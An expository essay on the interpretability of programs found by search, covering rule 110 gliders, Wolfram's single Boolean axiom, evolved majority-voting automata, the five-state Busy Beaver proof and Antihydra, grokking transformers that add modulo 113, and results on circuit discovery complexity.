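Rule 110 is a harder case, since nobody designed it to do anything. It is universal, and Zwirn and Delahaye listed it as a candidate for irreducibility. Its patterns include gliders, which move through a repeating background that Cook calls ether. In *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, Cook (2009) shows how to turn any Turing machine into a starting row for rule 110, using two simpler kinds of machine as intermediate steps.

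The first is a tag system, which works on a row of letters. At each step it reads the first letter, deletes a fixed number of letters from the front, and adds a string to the end that depends only on the letter it read. Liesbeth De Mol devised one that deletes two letters at a time. With the letters renamed, its rules are a → bc, b → a and c → aaa. Starting from three a's, it gives:

aaa → abc → cbc → caaa → aaaaa

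The system has turned three a's into five, which is (3 × 3 + 1)/2. When the number of a's is even, it halves that number. So three short rules carry out the steps of the "3x + 1" problem, an unsolved question about what happens to a number if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Other tag systems can imitate any Turing machine.

The second machine is a cyclic tag system, which Cook invented for this proof. It has only two letters, Y and N, and a list of strings that it uses in rotation. At each step it deletes the first letter of its row. If that letter was Y, it adds the current string to the end, and if it was N, it adds nothing. In either case it moves on to the next string in the list. With the list YYY, N and a starting row of Y, the first seven steps are:

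| Step | Letter deleted | Current string | New row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | YYY | YYY |
| 2 | Y | N | YYN |
| 3 | Y | YYY | YNYYY |
| 4 | Y | N | NYYYN |
| 5 | N | YYY | YYYN |
| 6 | Y | N | YYNN |
| 7 | Y | YYY | YNNYYY |

Cook notes that Wolfram's book shows an equivalent system over a million steps, and the graph looks random.

A cyclic tag system can imitate an ordinary one if each letter has a code with a single Y in it. For De Mol's system, a becomes YNN, b becomes NYN and c becomes NNY. The list holds the coded strings for bc, a and aaa, followed by three empty strings. When the system reads the code of the first letter, it reaches the Y when the matching string is current, so it adds that string. It then reads the code of the second letter while the empty strings are current, so it deletes that code and adds nothing. Together, these steps delete two letters and add the right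 string, as one step of the tag system does.

The last stage builds the cyclic tag system from gliders:

1. Groups of stationary gliders in the middle of the row represent the letters, with the first letter on the right.
2. The list of strings arrives from the right as an endless stream of gliders. In front of each string is a group called a leader.
3. When a leader hits the first letter, the letter disappears. If it was Y, the collision produces an "acceptor", and if it was N, a "rejector".
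4. An acceptor turns the gliders of the incoming string into "moving data", while a rejector destroys them. Either one then prepares the next leader.
5. The moving data passes through the remaining letters without changing them. On the far side it meets an "ossifier", a group of gliders coming from the left, which turns it into new stationary letters at the end of the row.

Each collision must happen at the right spacing, or it will produce the wrong gliders. For collisions with stationary letters, only the remainder of the distance after division by 4 matters, and for collisions with gliders from the left, only the remainder after division by 6. Cook checks that correctly spaced collisions always produce gliders with the correct spacing for their next collisions. By induction, every later collision is correct, however long the computation continues. This requires string lengths that are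 multiples of six, so he pads the strings.

His first design, from February 1994, contained a mistake. The spacings had to satisfy an equation in which one side was always odd and the other always even, so no choice of string lengths would have worked. He found and fixed the problem within weeks. Showing that a design must fail for all strings takes an account of its mechanism, because a test run can only show that it fails for particular ones.

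If the Turing machine halts, the system adds no more strings, and an ossifier eventually hits a stationary letter. The collision produces a kind of glider that appears in no other circumstances. Predicting whether this glider will ever appear is therefore as hard as the halting problem, so no general method can do it, even though Cook's account explains what the glider would mean and how it would arise.

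A defender of Wolfram could object that Cook designed the starting row. The leaders and ossifiers belong to his arrangement, and the gliders in a random starting row don't have such separate roles. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) also points out that the construction works only for cyclic tag systems and starting rows that meet certain conditions. So the proof explains only some of what rule 110 does. But Cook didn't design the gliders or the results of their collisions, which follow from the rule. His proof refutes the general claim that a system with no shortcut can't have a human-level explanation, though it gives little evidence of how often a program found by search will have one.

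### A proof that checks but that nobody understands

Wolfram has a good example on the other side. In January 2000 his computer search found a single axiom from which all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, follows. Wolfram, in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, gives it as:

((p · q) · r) · (p · ((p · r) · p)) = r

The dot can stand for NAND, the operation in Kashtan and Alon's circuits. The axiom is true of NAND, which is easy to check because three letters with two possible values each give only eight cases. For p = 1, q = 1 and r = 0, the left half is (1 · 1) · 0 = 0 · 0 = 1. The right half is 1 · ((1 · 0) · 1) = 1 · (1 · 1) = 1 · 0 = 1. Combining the two halves gives 1 · 1 = 0, which is r.

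The converse, that every law of Boolean algebra follows from this one equation, is much harder to prove. The proof has to derive three standard axioms that Henry Sheffer published in 1913. The Wolfram Data Repository's *Proof of Wolfram's Axiom for Boolean Algebra* describes how each step inserts one equation into another by matching patterns of symbols. A theorem-proving program found the whole derivation, and another program can check it.

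Wolfram, in *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, returned to it in January 2025. The current version has 307 steps. He concentrated on the first 104, which prove that a · b = b · a, because much of the work is over by then. Without intermediate results, getting from a · b to b · a takes 83,314 applications of the axiom, and near the middle the expression grows to a size of more than 60,000. He tried several ways of making the proof understandable:

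- Better notation: he looked for combinations of symbols that came up often enough to deserve names. Naming them would hardly have shortened the proof.
- Familiar landmarks: he had the program prove 1,341 theorems about NAND and looked for intermediate results that many of the proofs shared. All of them used the same 49, but these were mostly long equations from the start of each proof. When he allowed the program to assume all 49, the proof of a · b = b · a fell to 51 steps and was no easier to follow.
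- Meaning: he worked out which operations other than NAND satisfied each intermediate equation. The resulting sets had no obvious relation to one another.
- Language models: they produced false proofs, one of which assumed that (a · b) · c always equals a · (b · c), or wrote general essays about the real one. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this attempt is the least informative today.

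Wolfram concluded that progress would probably need a serious new idea, and he left the proof as an open challenge.

Everyone can agree that the theorem is true and that each step is valid, yet still have no account of the proof that a person could remember and reuse. Wolfram expects the same of trained networks. But the example doesn't show that irreducibility is the cause. The definition of irreducibility depends on a growth rate, which a single proof of 307 steps doesn't have. Wolfram also only asks whether irreducibility makes the difficulty inevitable.

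The difficulty may also come from this proof rather than from the theorem. The proving program doesn't look for the shortest proof. When Wolfram tested it on equations he knew could be proved in two steps, it usually took four. Other theorem provers found similar, often slightly longer, proofs of the axiom, but they search in similar ways.

The biggest difference between Cook's proof and the machine's is whether people can say what their parts are for. Cook can explain the purpose of a leader, which does the same job a million times. Apart from a · b = b · a, the most heavily used equations in the machine's proof don't seem to match anything in the mathematical literature.

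### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Quan Cheng of Tsinghua University reaches a stronger conclusion than Wolfram without relying on irreducibility. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, compares large language models (LLMs) with expert systems. These were the leading form of artificial intelligence in the 1980s, and developers built them by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if–then rules. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

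1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the assumption.

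The fourth step uses "expert system" in a narrower sense than the third. Historically, the rules people wrote down after interviewing specialists were weaker than language models, but that doesn't show that every possible set of readable rules is weaker. A complete set of rules extracted from a language model would count as an expert system under the third step and would be exactly as capable as the model, so the contradiction would disappear.

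Cheng answers that the failure was one of principle, because expertise consists of many quantities that continuously affect one another, and separate rules can't capture that. A cook carving an ox, for example, adjusts wrist, force and blade together. But mathematicians routinely describe continuous, interacting quantities with finite strings of symbols, such as the equations for the planets' orbits. Neural networks don't depend on exact continuous values either. Wolfram rounded the weights of a small network to discrete levels and found that it still worked if the levels weren't too coarse.

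A theorem also limits what Cheng can claim. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* reports that a form of logic is an upper bound on what transformers can compute in one pass, if the precision of their arithmetic grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. The logic uses statements about all, some or most positions in the text. So for any yes-or-no task that such a transformer performs, a formula made of discrete symbols gives the same answers. The formula might be far too long for anyone to read, and Cheng would have to argue from its length.

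The conclusion also goes further than the premises. Even if no readable set of rules covered the whole model, some valuable abilities could still have readable rules. Arithmetic, for example, is useful, and people can explain methods for doing it. Showing that the unexplainable part is "precisely" the valuable part would require a separate argument for each ability.

Cheng adds that a language model couldn't explain itself either, and cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and axioms that a program can list cannot prove some true statements about numbers. It doesn't prevent a system from containing a complete description of itself, and programmers have long written programs that print their own source code.

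The remaining argument is from experience, and it is reasonable. Specialists and programmers spent decades trying to write down rules for skills such as using language, and they fell far short of what trained networks now do. Any complete set of rules would therefore probably be too large for a person to take in. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are still valuable for science and for finding the most dangerous gaps in our understanding.

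### What interpretability researchers count as an explanation

Cheng's standard, a readable rule for every input, is one possible answer to what a general explanation of a network would be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a different one. For them, an explanation in this field has to meet four conditions:

- It is about the network itself, not the larger software system that uses it.
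- It refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- It goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so a test could show it to be wrong.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate stages also match the network's activity, layer by layer. For example, an account of the first of the two small rule 90 networks described earlier gives the right outputs for the second but is wrong about what happens inside it.

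Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding to decide whether some activity in a network represents a property. The property must be readable from the activity, the network must use that information, and replacing the activity must be able to cause predictable errors. In the first network for rule 90, unit B passes all three tests as a detector of "both neighbours black". It is on only when both neighbours are black, and disabling it causes errors in that case. If someone switches it on when only one neighbour is black, the output changes from black to white, as it would be if both were black.

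This standard conflicts with Wolfram's fourth premise, that an explanation must be simpler than the process it explains. An explanation that matches the network layer by layer has as many stages as the network and needn't be any quicker to run. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do ask for compression, but they mean a shorter description that helps someone understand. They point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. An irreducible process can still have a shorter description, as the eight digits of rule 30 show.

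Their definition also has a gap. The network's complete list of weights would reproduce its activity perfectly, so matching the layers can't distinguish an explanation from a copy. That distinction relies on the requirement that a person should understand the explanation, which is the least precise part of their account. They say this requirement depends on what the person already knows, what the explanation is for, and how much precision that purpose needs. For example, guaranteeing that a system is safe requires more detail than steering it roughly. They also accept that explaining a network may not be enough to explain a system that runs it repeatedly, such as a model that writes out long chains of thought.

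Ayonrinde and Jaburi see the real threat to interpretability as alien concepts, which matter to a network's behaviour but which nobody can translate into human terms. They call the opposite hope the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of a suitable kind, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either form or define "a suitable kind", but they think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true.

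Wolfram's conclusion comes close to denying the weak form, and he hasn't proved it either. His Boolean algebra proof has resisted understanding for 25 years, but finding a simple account of it would show little about language models, because the principle concerns systems that have learned general regularities from data, whereas the theorem prover only searched for a chain of equations.

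## How interpretability methods fare on programs nobody designed

If someone inspects a program and finds no mechanism, the program may not have one, or the inspection may have missed it. Researchers can find out how much a method misses by trying it on a system that people already understand.

### A test on a known processor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a simulated MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I computer, as if it were a brain. An almost identical chip ran the Atari Video Game System. An earlier team had photographed the 6502 under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulator accurate enough to run old games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

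Electrical engineering students learn that such a processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and that the decoded signals switch on other parts, such as the arithmetic unit or the registers, which hold numbers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders contain logic gates, and the gates contain transistors. A good analysis would recover at least some of this hierarchy.

For the ablations, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

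| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| none | 1,565 |
| one | 186 |
| two | 200 |
| all three | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the chip. The transistors in the second row belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that one game happened to need while starting and the others did not. Someone who knew nothing about processors might wrongly conclude from that row that the chip has transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong.

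The other methods also found real patterns that revealed little about how the chip works:

- Wiring: an algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections picked out those that store information and those that control three of the registers.
- Tuning: some transistors switched at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel. None of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed was directly responsible for brightness.
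- Rhythms: average activity in different regions of the chip oscillated much as it does in brain recordings, but these oscillations were by-products of the computation.
- Influence: a statistical test looked for regions whose past activity helps to predict another region's future. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where results of arithmetic collect. For Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.
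- Compression: when they summarised the activity of all the transistors as six signals, some of the six matched the chip's clock and another showed whether it was reading or writing memory.

Nobody could have worked out from these results that the chip carries out a list of instructions. The test was harsh in some ways, because the simulations covered only the games' start-up. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from ablations if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also point out that someone who already knew about adders could have searched for one.

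Engineers designed the chip, so the failure can't be due to alien organisation. It therefore weakens any argument that a mechanism is missing because inspection failed to find one, including Wolfram's argument from pictures of his evolved arrays.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, see the same weakness in research on neural networks. They argue that many studies use ablation or patching to find a component that affects some behaviour, and stop there. To explain the mechanism, researchers must also work out what the component does and how it works with the others. For example, they can locate the layers of a GPT model that carry a fact, but changing those layers isn't necessarily an effective way to change the fact. Similarly, neuroscientists long knew which brain circuits help process speech,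 but understood what each part does only after they had proposed the steps that the task requires.

### Cellular automata that vote

In the 1990s Melanie Mitchell, James Crutchfield, Rajarshi Das and their colleagues evolved cellular automata to determine whether most cells in a ring were black or white. The automaton starts from a ring of 149 cells, each randomly black or white. If most are black, they should all turn black, and otherwise they should all turn white. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of the three neighbours on either side, so the rule cannot count the black cells directly. The rule table has 2⁷ = 128 entries, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ rules.

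The obvious rule, in which each cell copies the majority of the seven cells it sees, almost never works. A block of four black cells never shrinks, because even the cells at its edges see all four, which is a majority of seven. The row soon freezes into black and white blocks.

Most of the evolutionary runs produced a crude improvement on this. Typically, the row turned white unless it contained a large enough black block, which then spread. Such rules were right for about 65 per cent of random rows. On rows of 999 cells they did little better than chance, because a long random row usually contains a large block of each colour.

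A few runs found rules that were right about 77 per cent of the time, and still right about 71 per cent of the time on rows of 999 cells. These rules produced patterns of white, black and checkerboard regions with moving borders. Crutchfield and his colleagues wrote a filter that recognised the three regular backgrounds and erased them. This left the borders as thin lines that travelled at fixed speeds and collided in a few predictable ways. The lines carried information across the row, much as gliders do in rule 110.

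A rule that Peter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin designed by hand in 1978 uses similar signals, and we can check it on paper. A white cell takes the majority colour of itself and the cells one and three places to its left. A black cell does the same with the cells one and three places to its right. Applying the rule to the borders gives:

- Where white is on the left and black on the right, the border stays still.
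- Where black is on the left and white on the right, a checkerboard appears and spreads by one cell per step in both directions.
- When the checkerboard has covered a whole block and meets the other colour beyond it, that colour advances into the checkerboard by three cells per step.

If the ring has one block of 90 black cells and one of 59 white cells, the checkerboard covers the white block after about 59 steps, when 31 black cells remain. Black then advances three cells per step on one side of the checkerboard, while the checkerboard keeps spreading by one cell per step on the other. The checkerboard therefore shrinks by two cells per step, and its 118 cells are gone after about 59 more steps. The whole row is then black, the colour of the longer block, although the program never counted the cells in either block.

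This rule correctly classifies about 82 per cent of random 149-cell rows. Mark Land and Richard Belew proved in 1995 that no two-colour automaton with a fixed neighbourhood can classify every row of every length correctly.

Wim Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell later tested the explanation of the evolved rules with a model that contained only the signals, their speeds and the results of their collisions, with no individual cells. The model closely predicted how often the evolved automata would be right. The signals therefore seem to account for most of the automata's performance, although nobody wrote them into the rule tables.

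### The five-state Busy Beaver

Evolution selects programs for a task, but researchers can also examine every program of a given size. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó proposed a game called Busy Beaver, in which players start every Turing machine with n states and two symbols on a tape of 0s. S(n) is the largest number of steps any of these machines takes before halting.

One of the winners for n = 2 has this table:

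| State | If the head reads 0 | If the head reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1 and halt |

It writes four 1s and halts at its sixth step, and S(2) = 6. The next values are S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To show that it was the winner, someone had to prove that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this.

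An online group, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024, two years after Tristan Stérin set up its website. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains the proof. A five-state table has ten entries, and each can contain any of 20 instructions or stay empty, so there are 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, possible tables. The proof fills in an entry only when a running machine first reaches it. It also skips machines that are copies of others with the states renamed or left and right exchanged. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

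| How the proof settles them | Machines |
|---|---|
| Running the machine for a while and looking for a halt or a loop | 175,373,810 |
| Tracking only which short strings of symbols can occur | 6,005,142 |
| Three more powerful automatic methods | 6,617 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Reusing the proof for an equivalent machine | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

The methods in the first two rows settled more than 99.99 per cent of the machines. The proof was not fully automatic, because for about 8,000 machines, most of them in the third row, it includes settings or other data that contributors had found in advance.

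Most of the methods that don't look for loops rely on a set of tape configurations that includes the starting one. One step from any member leads to another member, and no member is about to halt, so a machine that starts in the set never halts. For example, suppose that a machine in state A that reads a 0 writes a 1, moves right and switches to state B, and that in state B it does the same but switches to A. The set can then consist of every configuration in which the head is on a 0 with only 0s to its right.

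Such a set is an invariant, like the fact that explains merge sort, but it may not explain much. Once a machine is in a loop, anyone can work out its state at any later step, but for most of the six million machines in the table's second row, the group knows only that they never halt.

### The machines that needed individual proofs

The last 13 machines had remained unsolved for about twenty years. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, published a program that left 43 five-state machines unsolved. All 13 were among these 43 or a few others he had marked as easy to settle by hand.

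To prove that these machines never halt, contributors had to work out what the machines were doing. Skelet #10 contains two counters that represent numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, each the sum of the two before it). Any whole number can be written as a sum of Fibonacci numbers that aren't next to each other in the sequence. For example, 17 is 13 + 3 + 1, which the counter can record as 100101. The machine would halt if the two counters ever got out of step, but they never do.

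Five other machines keep a pair of ordinary binary counters. Skelet #17 keeps a list of whole numbers and updates it in a way related to Gray code, which counts by changing only one binary digit at a time. The machine's whole table has ten entries, but its formal proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

Skelet #1 appears chaotic for about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps. It then repeats a pattern of 8,468,569,863 steps forever, each time further along the tape. A computer running a billion steps per second would need more than 10³⁵ years to reach the repetition. Contributors found this repetition with accelerated simulation, which skips many steps at once. Skelet #1 looked chaotic but still had an enormous shortcut, which is a reason for caution when Wolfram treats complicated pictures as a sign of irreducibility.

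Programs that nobody designed thus turned out to contain counters and lists, which programmers often use. Blanchard and colleagues call them algorithms "in the wild". They also sorted the five-state machines into families by how their pictures look, but warn that machines with similar pictures can work in very different ways.

About 400 people exchanged some 135,000 messages on the group's chat server, and most contributors had no academic post. A contributor known as mxdys combined and extended their results in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The proof has 27,274 lines, plus another 10,553 that include most of the individual proofs, and Coq checks it in about 45 minutes. Readers who trust Coq need to examine only a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions.

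### Antihydra

With six states, the group found machines that it could describe completely and still not settle. The best known is Antihydra. Its tape keeps returning to the same form, with a row of a 1s, a single 0 and another row of b 1s. If x stands for b + 4, the machine starts with x = 8 and a = 0 and changes them by these rules:

- If x is even, x becomes 3x/2 and a rises by 2.
- If x is odd and a is at least 1, x becomes (3x − 1)/2 and a falls by 1.
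- If x is odd and a is 0, the machine halts.

| x | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 202 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 |

Antihydra halts only if the odd values of x ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even values came up like the two sides of a fair coin, a would tend to rise, and a simple calculation would give the chance of halting. Let p be the chance that a ever falls one below its present value. Half the time the next value of x is odd, and a falls at once. Otherwise a rises by 2 and has to fall by 3, which has probability p³. So:

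p = ½ + ½p³

The solution below 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. In computer runs, *a* has already risen above a billion, so the program would halt only if *a* fell by more than a billion. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of this at about one in 10^224,394,395.

This argument isn't a proof, because each value of x is determined by the one before it, not by a coin toss. Nobody knows how to show that such a sequence won't contain too many odd numbers. The unsolved 3x + 1 problem is difficult in a similar way. Probability arguments have also been wrong about other machines. They implied that some were certain to halt, but people later proved that those machines never do.

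The three rules fully explain how Antihydra works. They also shorten the computation, because one multiplication replaces all the head's movements along a row of symbols. But they don't show whether Antihydra will ever halt.

In 2025 the group had still not solved about 1,214 of the roughly 33 billion six-state machines, including about a dozen that seem as hard as Antihydra. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), deliberately alluding to Brady's mistaken prediction about S(5).

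### Networks that add on a clock

Modular addition wraps round as a clock does, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly memorised these pairs but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all of the others correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

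Nanda and his colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle. With modulus 7, the number n would become n sevenths of a full turn. The angles for 5 and 4 are 257.1° and 205.7°, which add up to 462.9°. Taking away a full turn leaves 102.9°, the angle for 2.

The network combines the angles without adding the numbers directly. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle and uses standard identities from trigonometry, such as this one, where w is the angle for the number 1:

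cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer. The network does this for several values of w at once, which Nanda and his colleagues call frequencies, and adds the scores. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7 with two frequencies, one of which doubles all the angles:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
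|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary angles | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Doubled angles | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Several frequencies are useful because a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one on one of them. With modulus 113 and a single frequency, the best wrong answers would score 0.998 and the right answer would score 1. The trained network relied on five frequencies, which multiply the basic angle by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

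Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Of the 512 units in its main hidden layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing those units' activity with the formulas raised the network's error measure by only 3 per cent and didn't change its accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made its performance much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. The explanation is still approximate, because the predicted scores account for about 95 per cent of the variation in the real ones and 79 units don't fit the formulas well.

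The account also explained the sudden improvement. Nanda and his colleagues measured how much the network depended on the five frequencies and found that the trigonometric method formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network still performed poorly on new pairs. Its performance on them improved suddenly when it lost what it had memorised.

Training penalised large weights, and the trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks did not learn to handle new pairs. The penalty therefore favoured an organised program indirectly, as Kashtan and Alon's changing goals did.

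### Rival accounts and a common method

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that later researchers found networks trained with different settings could solve the same task by different mechanisms. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named one of these the pizza, to distinguish it from the mechanism Nanda found, the clock.

The pizza first averages the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 5 and 4, the average is at an angle of 231.4°, half of 462.9°, so doubling the angle gives the sum. But if the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre and its direction is hard to use. Unlike the clock's scores, the pizza's scores therefore depend on how far apart the two inputs are. Researchers can tell the methods apart by comparing pairs with the same sum, which was impossible with the two small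 networks for rule 90.

Other findings made the methods seem more varied. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites work showing that networks without attention can use a method that does not rely on the trigonometric identities. Some simple networks use every available frequency, which would be 56 for modulus 113, whereas Nanda's transformer used five. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed a broader method that uses matrices in place of rotations, so it also covers tasks such as combining two reorderings of a list. Later work found no common method across such tasks.

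*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the networks for modular addition share a method at a more abstract level. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one candidate common to all the groups. For 5 + 4, the ordinary angles give the highest scores to 1, 2 and 3, the doubled angles give the highest scores to 2, 5 and 6, and only 2 is in both groups. This is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others. On this view, the clock and the pizza are different ways of carrying out the same method. Whether they count as one mechanism or two depends on how much detail an explanation needs.

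The method also appears in a different type of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model to add numbers shown as pictures. In a simplified version where each number always had the same picture, the researchers found periodic features that combine through the same trigonometric identities.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks that have learned to multiply modulo a prime use only a few frequencies, and that their units fall into clear groups, when examined with a form of Fourier analysis suited to multiplication. Earlier researchers had found nearly all frequencies in use, with no clear pattern, which the paper attributes to their using a form suited to addition. Several of them had concluded that the networks multiplied by a different method that was harder to interpret.

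The network turns multiplication into addition by using exponents, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 5 is 3^5 and 4 is 3^4, so they can be multiplied by adding the exponents 5 and 4. Exponents wrap round after 6, so the sum, 9, becomes 3, and 3^3 is 6 modulo 7. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 5 × 4 = 20, which is 6 modulo 7. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) notes that with modulus 113 the non-zero numbers form a similar cycle of 112, so the same kind of Fourier analysis applies. Researchers could have mistaken the multiplying network for an example of alien computation only because they had described it in the wrong terms.

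### What made reading possible

| Program | What people looked for | How they checked the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority automata | moving borders between regular backgrounds | a model of the borders alone predicted the accuracy |
| Five-state machines | loops and invariants, then counters and lists | Coq checked every machine |
| Antihydra | rules linking recurring forms of the tape | proof of the rules, but not of whether the machine halts |
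| Modular addition | a few frequencies | replacing or removing parts of the network |

In all four cases, researchers had a good idea of what kind of structure to look for. Jonas and Kording deliberately used general methods that did not assume a particular structure in the processor, and learned much less. Researchers with the wrong idea can also miss a mechanism, as happened with modular multiplication. If interpretability depends this heavily on prior ideas, a program may go unexplained for decades even though its mechanism is simple.

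How much work a program took to analyse had little to do with its size. Loop detection settled most five-state machines automatically, while others with tables of the same size took people months. Nanda and colleagues say that analysing the addition network took significant manual effort, and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this one task.

The checks also support different conclusions. Coq can verify a result about a five-state machine with as much certainty as a proof allows, but that result may be only whether the machine halts. The experiments on the addition network concern the whole computation, but they leave part of it unexplained. Nanda and his colleagues could also test all 12,769 possible inputs, which is impossible with a language model.

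These successes probably make programs found by search look easier to interpret than they generally are, because each task has a short exact description. Tom Lieberum, one of Nanda's co-authors, noticed periodic patterns inside the addition network, which mathematicians could already describe with Fourier analysis. There is no comparable mathematical theory of writing English, so researchers who study language models have much less idea of what to look for.

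## What is proved about the difficulty of interpreting a program

Researchers succeeded with the addition network and the five-state machines because they knew roughly what to look for. A fully general method would determine what any program does without that knowledge. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no such method can exist, even for very simple questions about a program's behaviour.

### Rice's theorem

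Rice's theorem is about properties of what a program computes, such as "it outputs 0 for every input". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a program T could always determine whether a program outputs 0 for every input. For any program p, we can write a program q that ignores its input, runs p, and outputs 0 if p stops. Then q outputs 0 for every input exactly when p stops. Running T on q would therefore determine whether p stops, but no program can do this for every p. Similar constructions work for other properties.

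Rice's theorem rules out a single method that is right about all programs. People can still settle a question about one program or a limited set of them, as the Busy Beaver group did for all the five-state machines. The theorem also allows a method that sometimes answers "don't know". It doesn't cover questions about how a program works, because it concerns only the function the program computes. The two small networks for rule 90 compute the same function, so the theorem doesn't apply to the difference between them.

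For a trained network, the obstacle is usually the amount of computation required. A single pass always stops, and there are finitely many inputs of any given length, so a computer could in principle answer any question about the outputs by trying every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens to try. Undecidable questions arise only if the model can write text without limit, because it could then simulate any Turing machine.

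### Finding circuits in a network

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how much computation interpretability researchers' searches require. They considered multi-layer perceptrons, which consist of layers of simple units and are also part of transformers. A circuit is a subset of the units, and it is sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network when all the other units are removed.

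A circuit can be sufficient for some inputs and fail on others. In the first small network for rule 90, the circuit without unit B fails only when both neighbours are black. A researcher who tested only the other three cases would think that B was unnecessary.

The table shows how hard several searches are. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be converted into it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no polynomial-time method solves NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved this.

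| What the researcher wants | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a certain size | NP-complete | probably harder than NP |
| A few units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A few units to patch so that the output changes as desired | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A few units that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
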